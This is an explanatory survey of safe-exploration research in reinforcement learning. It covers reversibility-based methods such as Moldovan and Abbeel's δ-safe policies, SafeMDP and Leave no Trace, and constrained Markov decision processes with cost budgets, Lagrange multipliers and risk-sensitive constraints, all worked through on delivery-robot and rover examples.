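# Safe exploration as constrained reinforcement learning, 2016 to 2020

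## What is the safe exploration problem?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm in the process. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by acting and receiving rewards. An agent can lose ten thousand video games without doing any harm, but one learning to fly a helicopter may destroy it with its first serious mistake. Engineers in industrial control were working on the problem by 2008, and AI safety researchers took it up in 2016. Over the next four years, much of their work came to use constrained reinforcement learning, a mathematical formulation in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a separately measured cost under a limit.

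### Learning by trying

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that is in state 65, takes action 2 and receives a reward of 7, then takes action 1 and receives −4. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run, so it has to work that out from the rewards.

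The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one game or one flight, and the return is the total reward over the episode. Many researchers use a discounted total instead, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. This goal doesn't include what happens during training, so forty crashes along the way don't lower the final policy's score.

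Some agents learn a model of the environment, which predicts the state that will follow each action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines model-free algorithms as those that don't learn such a model and find good policies by trial and error alone. Most of the agents that learned Atari games in the 2010s were model-free. A model-free agent cannot foresee a crash it has never experienced.

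An agent without prior knowledge can't simply stick to what it knows, as *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) explains. Suppose that one action in the starting state is good and every other action leads somewhere bad. The agent can't conclude that the good action is good until it has tried the others and compared the results. Some exploration is therefore unavoidable, and the choice is how to explore.

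### Why standard exploration ignores danger

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as taking the action the agent currently rates best with probability 1 − ε, and a random action with probability ε. If ε = 0.1 and one of ten available actions is always fatal, the random draw lands on the fatal action about once in 100 steps, and the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is roughly 1 in 23,000. Even an agent that has learned to rate the fatal action correctly will keep drawing it at the same rate, because the random draw ignores the ratings.

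R-max, Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm, explores by assuming the best about unfamiliar actions instead of choosing actions at random. The agent keeps a model in which every unfamiliar action gives the maximum possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where every action yields the maximum. It computes the best plan for this model and follows it, so it heads for whatever it knows least about. It updates its model of where an action leads only after recording the result a set number of times, and in the formula that number grows with the cube of the number of states.

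Suppose an R-max agent takes an action that wrecks its machine, and engineers repair the machine and start again. The agent has seen the poor reward, but its model still has the imaginary state coming next, so the action will usually still look attractive and the agent will wreck the machine again. R-max learns a model, so the problem isn't limited to model-free agents. Brafman and Tennenholtz thought their results were interesting mainly for environments in which every state can always be reached from every other, which rules out wrecks.

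### The problem as posed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the paper that made safe exploration a standard topic of AI safety, uses both methods as examples. It describes five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and sorts accidents by what went wrong. In some, the designer has written down the wrong objective. Safe exploration concerns accidents in which the objective may be right, and the agent would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, but it acts before it has learned enough. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

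"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) notes that epsilon-greedy and R-max make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. More sophisticated exploration could be worse, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan over many steps may do more damage than one that acts at random. Yet people manage to explore without much danger. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes only a tiny bit of prior knowledge to see which is safer. The example assumes that the buyer already knows something about tigers, whereas a model-free agent that starts from nothing has no such knowledge and no reason to look for a safer way to learn.

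Engineers already had a practical solution, which was to hard-code their prior knowledge of what could go wrong. In a robot helicopter, for example, a hard-coded manoeuvre to gain altitude might override the learned policy whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time. But they objected that the list of possible failures grows as agents become more autonomous and their surroundings more complex. Designers are unlikely to anticipate every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, so Amodei and colleagues wanted a more principled method. They cited no case in which a hard-coded list had failed, and argued only from the number of possible failures. The argument seems right, but it applies equally to any later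 method that requires designers to specify the unsafe events in advance.

They then described six routes that research had taken or could take:

1. Change what the agent optimises so that rare disasters weigh more. It could maximise its worst-case return, keep the probability of a very bad return small, or accept a penalty for variance.
2. Start from demonstrations. An agent that has seen an expert's near-optimal behaviour may need little exploration, and designers can limit how far it strays from the expert's policy.
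3. Explore in simulation, then act more conservatively in the real world. Some real exploration will probably remain necessary, since simulators don't capture complex situations perfectly.
4. Bound the exploration to a region where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm, as with a quadcopter high above the ground. One version defines safety as reversibility, so that the agent can always get back to where it was.
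5. Use a trusted policy together with a model of the environment, and allow only those actions from which the trusted policy could recover. A dive towards the ground is fine if the trusted policy can pull out in time.
6. Ask a human about potentially unsafe actions. The agent may act too often or too fast for that, so it would have to judge which actions are worth a question and find something harmless to do while it waits.

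Every approach on this list except changing the objective gives the agent knowledge that it didn't gain from its own mistakes. An agent that optimizes for its worst case still needs such knowledge, because it has to find out what the worst case is.

Human overseers can be inattentive as well as slow. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, applied the idea of safe exploration to self-driving cars, which companies test on public roads partly to gather training data. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. A personal phone had distracted the car's human operator throughout the trip. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and US crash investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. The fit with reinforcement learning is loose, because the car wasn't trying out manoeuvres to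 learn what reward they would bring. But even an algorithm that knows when to ask for help depends on its overseer paying attention.

Amodei and colleagues also asked for a set of test environments with traps that catch unwary agents but follow enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict and avoid them. Autonomous helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already had some traps of this kind, but an agent can memorise the dangers peculiar to one simulator. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted conceptually distinct traps, covering both physical and abstract catastrophes, and eventually a single architecture that could learn to avoid all of them. OpenAI's later benchmark Safety Gym, which puts simulated robots among physical hazards, meets part of that request.

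### What earlier researchers had worked out

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues had already defined the problem for industrial plants in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Most of them worked at Siemens, and they wanted agents that could learn on a real gas turbine without breaking it. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. A state is critical if such a policy exists but at least one action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

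The supercritical label matters most, because danger often arrives before any visible damage. Hans and colleagues built a small turbine simulation with two variables, fuel and a "humming" in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. At every step the humming is multiplied by twice the fuel level, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5, and the agent can change the fuel by only 0.05 at a time. By their equations, arriving at fuel 0.9 and humming 3 gives a reward of about 2.9, far more than the 1.17 or so that the best policy averages, so an agent that judged safety by its current reward would enter this state. But failure is already unavoidable. Even if the agent cuts fuel at every step from then on, humming climbs to 5.1, 8.2 and 12.2, and on the third step the reward drops to −3.6, below the threshold τ of −1.

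Hans and colleagues' method needs a backup policy and a safety function. The backup policy leads the system from a critical state back to a safe one. Before the agent acts, the safety function estimates the lowest reward that will follow if the agent takes a given action and then switches to the backup policy. The agent starts in a safe state and widens the explored area level by level. In two experiments it never crossed the threshold, and the data it collected were enough to learn policies that averaged between 1.132 and 1.166, against an optimum of 1.166. Exploring cautiously barely reduced performance, at least in a deterministic problem with two variables. One experiment relied on a ready-made safe controller and the other on 324 recorded transitions from a teacher, so here too the crucial knowledge came from outside. Hans and colleagues left high-dimensional problems to future work.

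*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change the agent's objective and those that change only how it explores.

For the first branch, they reproduce an example of two policies with expected returns of 311 and 310 (leaving out a small term common to both). The first is better under the ordinary criterion. But its return can fall to 44, while the second always returns 310, so an agent that maximises the worst case picks the second. Strict worst-case reasoning tends to paralyse an agent, since it gives full weight to disasters that may never happen. Other criteria in this branch trade return against a measure of risk, or maximise return subject to constraints.

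Methods that change how the agent explores either use outside knowledge, through initial training, demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or guide the agent with a measure of risk. García and Fernández acknowledge that these methods overlap with those that change the agent's objective, because an agent with a different objective also explores differently.

They described most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions" and argued that an agent learning from scratch by random exploration must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. In high-risk environments, they concluded, no agent can avoid such states completely without some external knowledge. Some methods intended to measure risk have the same flaw, because the agent has to end up in error states repeatedly to learn the probability of ending in one. An agent learning to fly a helicopter, for example,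 would have to crash it repeatedly.

### Why it was easy to take up

Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied of the problems we discuss in this document". Newcomers could build on existing definitions and algorithms. Many of the methods had never been tried with deep neural networks, which by then produced the best results in the field, so a researcher could start by testing an existing method on a deep reinforcement learning agent.

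It probably also helped that safe exploration let researchers postpone the question of what counts as harm. To stop an agent from causing side effects, researchers first have to define a "change to the environment", and Amodei and colleagues showed that simple definitions easily go wrong. For example, an agent penalised for any departure from the initial state will also resist changes that people make. In safe exploration, the researcher can declare that touching a certain object is unsafe and count the touches.

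Researchers quickly took up the problem. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) treated safe exploration as a matter of constraints that a data-centre cooling unit or a robot must never violate. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) found enough new algorithms since García and Fernández's 2015 survey to justify another one. In AI safety, the approach that grew most was the one García and Fernández had classed under constrained criteria, whose standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. Their survey had already noted that the right threshold is hard to choose and that a constraint of this kind doesn't prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

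## Why not require that every action can be undone?

Safe exploration research is motivated by the fear that some mistakes are permanent. One definition of safety addresses this fear directly by allowing an agent to take only actions it can undo. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) formalized this idea in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, four years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed reversibility as one of several possible approaches.

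An environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, which means it can eventually recover from any mistake. R-max and most other exploration algorithms with performance guarantees assume ergodicity, but physical machines rarely have it. A helicopter, for example, can't recover from a crash. Human learners allow for this. A novice with a radio-controlled helicopter spins up the blades until it barely lifts off, puts it back down, and for a long time keeps it low enough to land safely if the power is cut.

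### A probable way home

A guaranteed way back would be too much to ask, because there is nearly always some small chance of an unlucky run of events that breaks the machine. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a safety level δ, such as 0.98. Suppose that someone recalls the agent at a random time T. The agent's exploration policy πₒ is δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ for which

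Pr(the agent gets home, following πₒ until T and πᵣ afterwards) ≥ δ.

Safety here is a property of whole policies. Forbidding dangerous states and actions wouldn't be enough, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can take the same action in the same state and differ only in how often they do so or what they do next.

The probability in the formula covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. Suppose an agent knows there is a way back, but thinks the upper path and the lower path are equally likely to be the right one. Some policy leads home in each environment the agent considers possible, but the agent still shouldn't go, because it would have to guess which policy to follow. So Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that works well enough across all the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

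Averaging those environments and planning for the average is also a mistake. For example, a room's door might be either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to open the door has a one-in-two chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get out. In reality, it has a one-in-two chance of staying in the room for ever. Moldovan and Abbeel criticised Hans and colleagues' turbine method on similar grounds, because it based its safety assessment on a best estimate of how the plant behaves without accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate.

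Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a cautious approximation. They use the averaged model but subtract a penalty for every action whose outcome the agent is unsure of. If the agent believes that a move will work with probability p and otherwise leave it where it is, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 0.5 when p is one half. They proved that the corrected figure never exceeds the true chance of getting home. In the door example, the corrected figure is 0, while the true chance is one half.

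The calculation then has two steps:

1. Find the best return policy. This is an ordinary planning problem, and its solution gives every state a minimum chance of getting home.
2. Find the policy that explores most, subject to the constraint that the expected chance of getting home is at least δ.

The second step is a constrained Markov decision process, the model that later researchers used for costs. The agent takes one action, updates its beliefs and recalculates.

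The approximation makes the agent too cautious. In one small test world, moving east was safe with probability 0.8, because only one of five possible heights for an unseen square would block the way back. The approximation put the chance of failure at 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the agent moved east only when the user set δ at 0.6 or lower.

The main experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height maps made from orbit. Radio signals took 16.6 minutes to arrive, and the rover could cover about 20 metres before it received new instructions, so it had to choose its own route. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in a crater. Moldovan and Abbeel ran the simulation for 15,000 steps at each of several safety levels and measured how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain, using the fall in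 the entropy of its height map.

| Safety level δ | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, where it could learn little. Even the strictest of these constraints therefore more than doubled how much the rover learned. A constraint of 0.98 calculated from the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as no constraint, so the point about beliefs mattered in practice.

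These figures come from a single simulated site. The agent resets its home to its current position each time it replans, so δ applies to each plan, not to the whole expedition. A long trip at δ = 0.98 can therefore carry more than a 2% risk of being stranded. The rover also began with a rough map and an accurate model of how slopes affect it, which a model-free agent doesn't have.

### Expanding a known safe region

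Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reduced the computation by checking separately whether a state is safe and whether the agent can get back from it, which Moldovan and Abbeel had treated together. The agent is assumed to know where each action leads, but not the value of a safety measure, such as one based on the steepness of the ground, which must stay above a threshold at every step. It can take noisy readings of this measure where it stands, and it assumes that nearby places have similar values. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the readings to predict the measure at unvisited places, with a margin of error for each prediction.

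The algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a small set of states known to be safe. In each round it looks for further states that meet all of these conditions:

- even a pessimistic forecast puts the state above the safety threshold;
- the agent can reach it from the set it already trusts;
- the agent can return from it to that set by passing only through states that also look safe.

SafeMDP narrows the qualifying states to those where a good reading might show that more states are safe, then sends the agent to the most uncertain of them. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses, the agent never takes an unsafe step and still maps everything it could have reached safely, to within a set accuracy. The proof needs the smoothness assumption and the safe starting set, without which, they wrote, the goal is hopeless.

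SafeMDP was tested on a 120 by 70 metre patch of simulated Martian terrain with a crater in one corner and a hill in another. Within 525 rounds it explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. This run used narrower safety margins than the proof requires, so it shows what the algorithm can do in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

In the comparison runs, a version that respected the slope threshold but didn't check for a way back soon reached a spot with no safe path onward. Another version checked for a way back but had no slope threshold. It drove over the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move, because its model of movement treated Mars as flat, which made every square seem reachable. Turchetta and colleagues concluded that neither requirement is enough alone. The second version failed partly because of the set-up, since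 an agent that knew how slopes limit its movement would have seen that the crater had no exit. But any test of reversibility depends on what the agent's model includes.

### Learning to undo

Both methods plan over a grid of states, and a walking robot has far too many states for that. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had the agent learn to return to its starting state while it learned its task. Part of the motive was convenience, because when a robot knocks the object it is handling off the table, learning stops until someone puts it back.

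Their agent has two policies. The forward policy earns reward for the task. The reset policy earns reward for bringing the agent back to something like its starting condition, for instance standing upright near the origin. Training goes as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value estimate, written Q, predicts how much reset reward would follow if the agent took that action. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q is simply the probability of getting back.
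3. If Q is below a threshold Q_min, the agent doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.
4. Otherwise the agent acts and the forward policy learns from the result. After a fixed number of steps the reset policy takes over anyway and practises getting back.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the agent asks for a hard reset, in which a person, or here the simulator, puts everything back.

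At first the agent can get back from very few places. As the reset policy improves, Q rises in more states and the forward policy is allowed to go further. Value estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where the agent needs them most, so Eysenbach and colleagues normally trained 20 separate estimators and had the agent abort if any estimate fell below the threshold. On a task in which a robot arm pushes a puck, an agent with a single estimator failed to learn and still needed many hard resets.

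In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78%, while the agent still solved the task in as many steps as before. On the puck task, where the arm can knock the puck out of reach, the method learned somewhat more slowly than standard training but reached the same reward with half the hard resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a substantially higher reward, probably because it spent less time lying at the bottom of the cliff.

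The puck agent needed fewer hard resets when it was allowed more attempts to get back before calling for help. With one attempt, it used 64% fewer than standard training. Four attempts cut the remaining resets by a further factor of 2.5 and reduced the reward by less than 25%. All of these experiments were simulations. For the puck and the running robot, Eysenbach and colleagues used only five random seeds and reported medians over the seeds that solved the task, which overstates the method's performance wherever a seed failed.

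The number of hard resets fell but seldom reached zero. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed rescuing. García and Fernández had made the same criticism of risk measures in general. Learning from such failures is tolerable when the failure is a puck on the floor, but much less so when it is a crashed car. The method also counts all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Eysenbach and colleagues suggested that a later version could assign a penalty to each kind of reset, but a designer would then have to set those penalties.

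### Parcels and injuries

Ray, Achiam and Amodei rejected reversibility as a general definition of safety in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the OpenAI paper that introduced Safety Gym. They granted that it can be a good rule of thumb in robotics, but objected that it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. They credited this objection to a 2014 overview by Pecka and Svoboda.

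Requiring that every action can be undone would stop a delivery robot from doing its job. Handing over a parcel is harmless, but the robot can't undo it without taking the parcel back from the customer. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title as their 2012 paper, Moldovan and Abbeel recognized that their method doesn't suit such tasks. They assumed that the agent can reach its goal and then return to the start, and expected this to hold in most interesting problems. Eysenbach and colleagues made a similar assumption. One of their grid worlds had two equally rewarding goals, and the agent could return from only one of them. The reset policy kept the agent out of the other. If that had been the only goal, the policy would have stopped the agent from doing its task.

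A designer can make the rule workable for the parcel robot by requiring only that it return to the depot, with or without the parcel. But this means deciding that the robot's location must be recoverable and the parcel's need not be. Someone has to make a similar decision about everything else the robot can affect, which means judging which changes matter.

Requiring reversibility can also permit harmful actions. If a robot arm hits a bystander and then swings back to its starting position, the action counts as reversible when the agent's description of the world covers only the arm. Adding the bystander to the description would still allow injuries that heal, such as bruises, because Moldovan and Abbeel's definition requires only an eventual return. They mentioned a stricter version with a deadline, which would rule out slow-healing injuries but still permit any amount of pain that ended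 in time.

So reversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and the objection succeeds against anyone who defines safety as reversibility alone. But a reversibility requirement has the advantage that nobody needs to list the harms, whereas a cost function records only the events its designer thought to include. In the Martian simulations, each move down into the crater was harmless, and a cost function that counted steep climbs would have stayed at zero all the way in. The rover that obeyed only the slope threshold got stuck this way. Requiring a way back keeps a rover out of such places even if no designer has thought of craters.

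Hand-written rules also grow in number as designers add exceptions. Eysenbach and colleagues pointed out that a robot should avoid hitting itself, except when clapping, and they saw early aborts as a way to learn such rules automatically. Designers still had to write a reward for returning to the start, but describing one acceptable condition is usually easier than describing every unacceptable one.

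Ray and colleagues conceded that constrained reinforcement learning normally needs designers to specify cost functions, and that mistakes in them could make an agent unsafe. They proposed learning the costs from human data, which means collecting people's judgements instead of specifying the costs by hand. This approach doesn't by itself cover harms that nobody has judged.

Moldovan and Abbeel's framework accepts several constraints at once, so researchers could require a minimum chance of returning to the starting state and also limit particular harms. Under a cost budget alone, an irreversible event counts only if the cost function assigns it a cost.

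## How does a cost budget express safety?

A cost budget is the most harm a designer will accept, expressed as a number that the agent's expected total cost must not exceed. Researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book for the underlying model, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The book deals with engineering problems that have several objectives, such as maximising throughput while keeping delays short.

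### The model

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, the probability of starting in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A CMDP adds cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ and a limit for each, d₁, …, dₘ. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a cost function assigns a number to every step, just as the reward function does, and the expected cost of a policy π is

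J_Cᵢ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The feasible set Π_C contains every policy with J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for all i. The problem is to find the policy in Π_C with the highest expected return J(π).

If the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, a policy's expected cost is its average number of unsafe steps per episode. The examples below are undiscounted unless noted.

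Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The short one earns 10 at a cost of 40, and the long one earns 6 at a cost of 5. The budget is 25, the figure OpenAI used in its Safety Gym experiments. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected cost is 5 + 35p and its expected reward is 6 + 4p. The largest p within the budget is 4/7, which gives an expected reward of about 8.29. So the best feasible policy takes the short route on four trips out of seven, on average. Each of those trips costs 40, well over the budget, but the other three cost 5 each, which brings the average down to 25.

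An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but a CMDP may need a small amount of randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. The robot has one constraint and needs one extra action.

Even a little randomness can be hard to defend, as Szepesvári (2020) points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. If a website randomly chooses what each customer sees, people will ask who is accountable and why one customer got a different page from another. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make the choices reproducible, but people could still ask both questions. Without randomness, though, the robot would have to take the long route every time and earn only 6, and in larger problems even checking whether any non-random policy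 meets the constraints is NP-hard.

### Finding the best feasible policy

When the problem is small and the designer knows all the probabilities, a linear program gives the exact answer. Its unknowns are state-action frequencies. Each frequency x(s, a) is the discounted share of its time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Require every x(s, a) to be at least 0.
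2. Require the time spent in each state to match the starts there plus the arrivals from other states: Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′)P(s | s′, a′), where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P gives the chance of moving to s, and the last sum covers all pairs s′, a′.
3. Require the total of x(s, a) times cost to be at most (1 − γ)d.
4. Maximise the total of x(s, a) times reward.
5. Read off the policy. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of the frequencies for that state.

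The method works because reward and cost are both weighted sums of the frequencies. The robot makes a single choice per trip, so the program maximises 10x₁ + 6x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 40x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ 25, where x₁ and x₂ are the frequencies of its two options. The solution is x₁ = 4/7.

But the second step needs the transition probabilities, which a model-free agent doesn't have. The program also has one unknown for every state-action pair. A robot with ten joints, each in one of 100 positions, already has 10²⁰ states.

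For larger problems researchers turn the limit into a price. They choose a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and form

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

This sets up a game in which the agent picks a policy to maximize L, and an opponent then picks λ to minimize it. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can drive L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and the agent keeps its full return. The agent's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within the budget.

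Without the constant 25λ, the short route scores 10 − 40λ and the long route scores 6 − 5λ. The scores are equal, at 5.43, when λ = 4/35, or about 0.114. Adding back 25λ gives 8.29, the same answer as the linear program. Altman proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under appropriate conditions, the original linear program and its dual, which solves for multipliers such as λ, have the same optimal value. The multiplier is also the reward gained per unit of extra budget, so raising the budget from 25 to 26 would earn the robot another 4/35 per trip on average.

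A designer who knows the right multiplier still cannot rely on subtracting λ times the cost from the reward and training an ordinary agent. Szepesvári calls the belief that this works the "scalarization fallacy". The robot always takes the short route if the multiplier is below 4/35 and always takes the long one if it is above. At exactly 4/35 every mixture of the two scores the same, so the agent has no reason to choose 4/7. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe once the opponent can adapt. The multiplier likewise has to keep responding to the policy, and many training algorithms adjust it as the agent learns.

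### The case against a fixed penalty

Ray and colleagues argued that safety requirements should be constraints because a designer can say what outcome is acceptable but can't work out the corresponding penalty before training. The robot's designer may know that an average cost of 25 is tolerable. To find the penalty of 4/35, the designer would also need to know the reward and cost of both routes, which the robot is meant to discover during training.

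A designer who guesses the penalty may set it too low or too high. If it is below 0.114 per unit of cost, the robot always takes the short route. If it is above 1.2, even the long route scores below zero, so the robot does best by staying at the depot. Ray and colleagues cited earlier experiments in which fixed penalties had caused such problems.

The right penalty also changes with the task. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 0.2, which keeps the robot on the long route. Customers then pay more for speed, so the short route earns 20. The robot now takes the short route on every trip, and its average cost rises from 5 to 40, although neither route has become more dangerous. Under a budget of 25, the robot would still take the short route on 4/7 of its trips, as it did before.

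Ray and colleagues conjectured, but didn't test, that this independence would let designers reuse constraints. A robot might need a different reward for each product it assembles, but the same cost for striking a human would apply throughout.

They also objected that a fixed penalty doesn't keep the agent safe during training, even if the final policy is safe. A CMDP on its own doesn't either. As Ray and colleagues acknowledged, the definition specifies which policies are acceptable but not how the agent can reach one safely, so an algorithm has to provide the method.

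The designer still has to choose the budget, which García and Fernández had noted is hard. But when the cost counts unsafe steps, the designer can compare the budget with the number of unsafe steps the agent takes. A penalty of 0.114 can't be checked this way, so the argument for constraints seems right on this point.

Ray and colleagues' argument that below some level, further reductions in cost no longer make a system meaningfully safer, and that the budget marks this level, is weaker. It fits a robot that must keep a certain distance from a wall, but not injuries, where going from 24 to 0 matters a great deal. An agent with a budget of 25 will use all of it if that earns more reward.

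### What an average permits

Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and an agent is safe throughout 98% of its 1,000-step episodes but unsafe at every step of the other 2%. Its expected cost per episode is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is within a budget of 25. An agent that takes 20 unsafe steps in every episode has the same expected cost. A budget on expected cost therefore doesn't distinguish between a robot that often brushes against furniture and one that occasionally runs out of control, though most people would see a large difference between them.

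The average also covers starting states. In one of Szepesvári's examples, the agent starts in either a left-hand or a right-hand state, and its average score on a safety signal must be at least 0. On the right it scores +1 without doing anything. On the left it can stay put and score 0, or make a move that scores −1. If at least half of the episodes start on the right, the agent can make the bad move every time it starts on the left and still meet the constraint, because the +1 scores offset the −1 scores.

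Counting unsafe steps understates the harm of irreversible events. If the agent destroys something irreplaceable and the cost function records one unsafe step, the event adds only 1 to the episode's total cost. A budget of 25 would allow this in every episode, with 24 left over. Scraping along a wall for 30 steps would exceed the budget, while a crash that ends the episode at once would add only 1.

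A designer can assign the event a higher cost. If the event costs 1,000 and nothing else has a cost, a budget of 25 lets the agent cause it in up to 2.5% of episodes, because 0.025 × 1,000 = 25. In general, under a budget of d, an event with cost c can happen in up to a fraction d/c of episodes. Unlike a penalty, this limits how often the event happens regardless of the reward it brings. But limiting it to one episode in a million requires a cost of 25 million. An agent at that limit would have about a 1% chance of causing the event in 10,000 training episodes, so its measured cost would usually be zero.

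Discounting further reduces the cost of late events. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for about 0.66% of its undiscounted value. An irreversible event with a cost of 1,000 at that step adds only 6.6 to the discounted total, so the agent could cause it at that step in every episode and stay within the budget.

A better remedy is to give the irreversible event its own cost function and budget. If the event has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.001 and costs aren't discounted, the event may happen in at most one episode in 1,000, and the agent can't make up for more such events by causing fewer scratches. Moldovan and Abbeel's minimum chance of getting home works in much the same way. Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but Ray and colleagues combined them into one constraint for their experiments.

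### Stricter constraints

Researchers have proposed several constraints that limit more than just the average cost. The table applies them to the delivery robot and to the agent that is unsafe throughout 2% of its episodes. The limit is 25 except in the last row, and both 5% figures are illustrative.

| Constraint | Requirement | Most the robot may use the short route | Agent unsafe in 2% of episodes |
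|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average over all episodes is at most 25 | 57% of trips | Allowed |
| Chance constraint | At most 5% of episodes cost more than 25 | 5% | Allowed |
| Conditional value at risk | The worst 5% of episodes average at most 25 | 2.9% | Ruled out |
| Limit on every episode | No episode costs more than 25 | Never | Ruled out |
| Zero budget | No episode has any cost | Never, and the long route is out too | Ruled out |

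A chance constraint limits how often an episode goes badly, but not how badly it goes. It can fit into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) if the agent's state includes the running total of cost. For example, to let the total pass 25 in at most 5% of episodes, the designer assigns a separate cost of 1 when the total first passes 25 and sets the budget for that cost at 0.05.

One common safety constraint limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any time during an episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this constraint quite challenging to solve directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This substitute is conservative because the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode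 therefore guarantees that at least 99% of episodes are entirely safe. The bound is uninformative for a budget of 25, because a probability is never more than 1.

Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. If 2% of an agent's episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, its average cost is 20, but the average over its worst 5% is 20/0.05 = 400. For an agent with 20 unsafe steps in every episode, both averages are 20. A constraint on conditional value at risk can therefore distinguish these two agents, but it needs good estimates of rare episodes, of which the agent has the fewest examples.

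Per-state constraints limit the cost of the next action in each state, so the agent can't offset a high cost in one state with low costs in others. In the version that Ray and colleagues attribute to Dalal and colleagues, the expected cost over the policy's possible actions must stay below the limit in every state. A limit of 0.025 per step, which is 25 spread over 1,000 steps, rules out the agent that is unsafe throughout some episodes, because in those episodes it passes through states where its expected cost is 1. But the delivery robot chooses its route in a single state, and because the constraint averages over that random choice, the robot could still take the short route 57% of the time.

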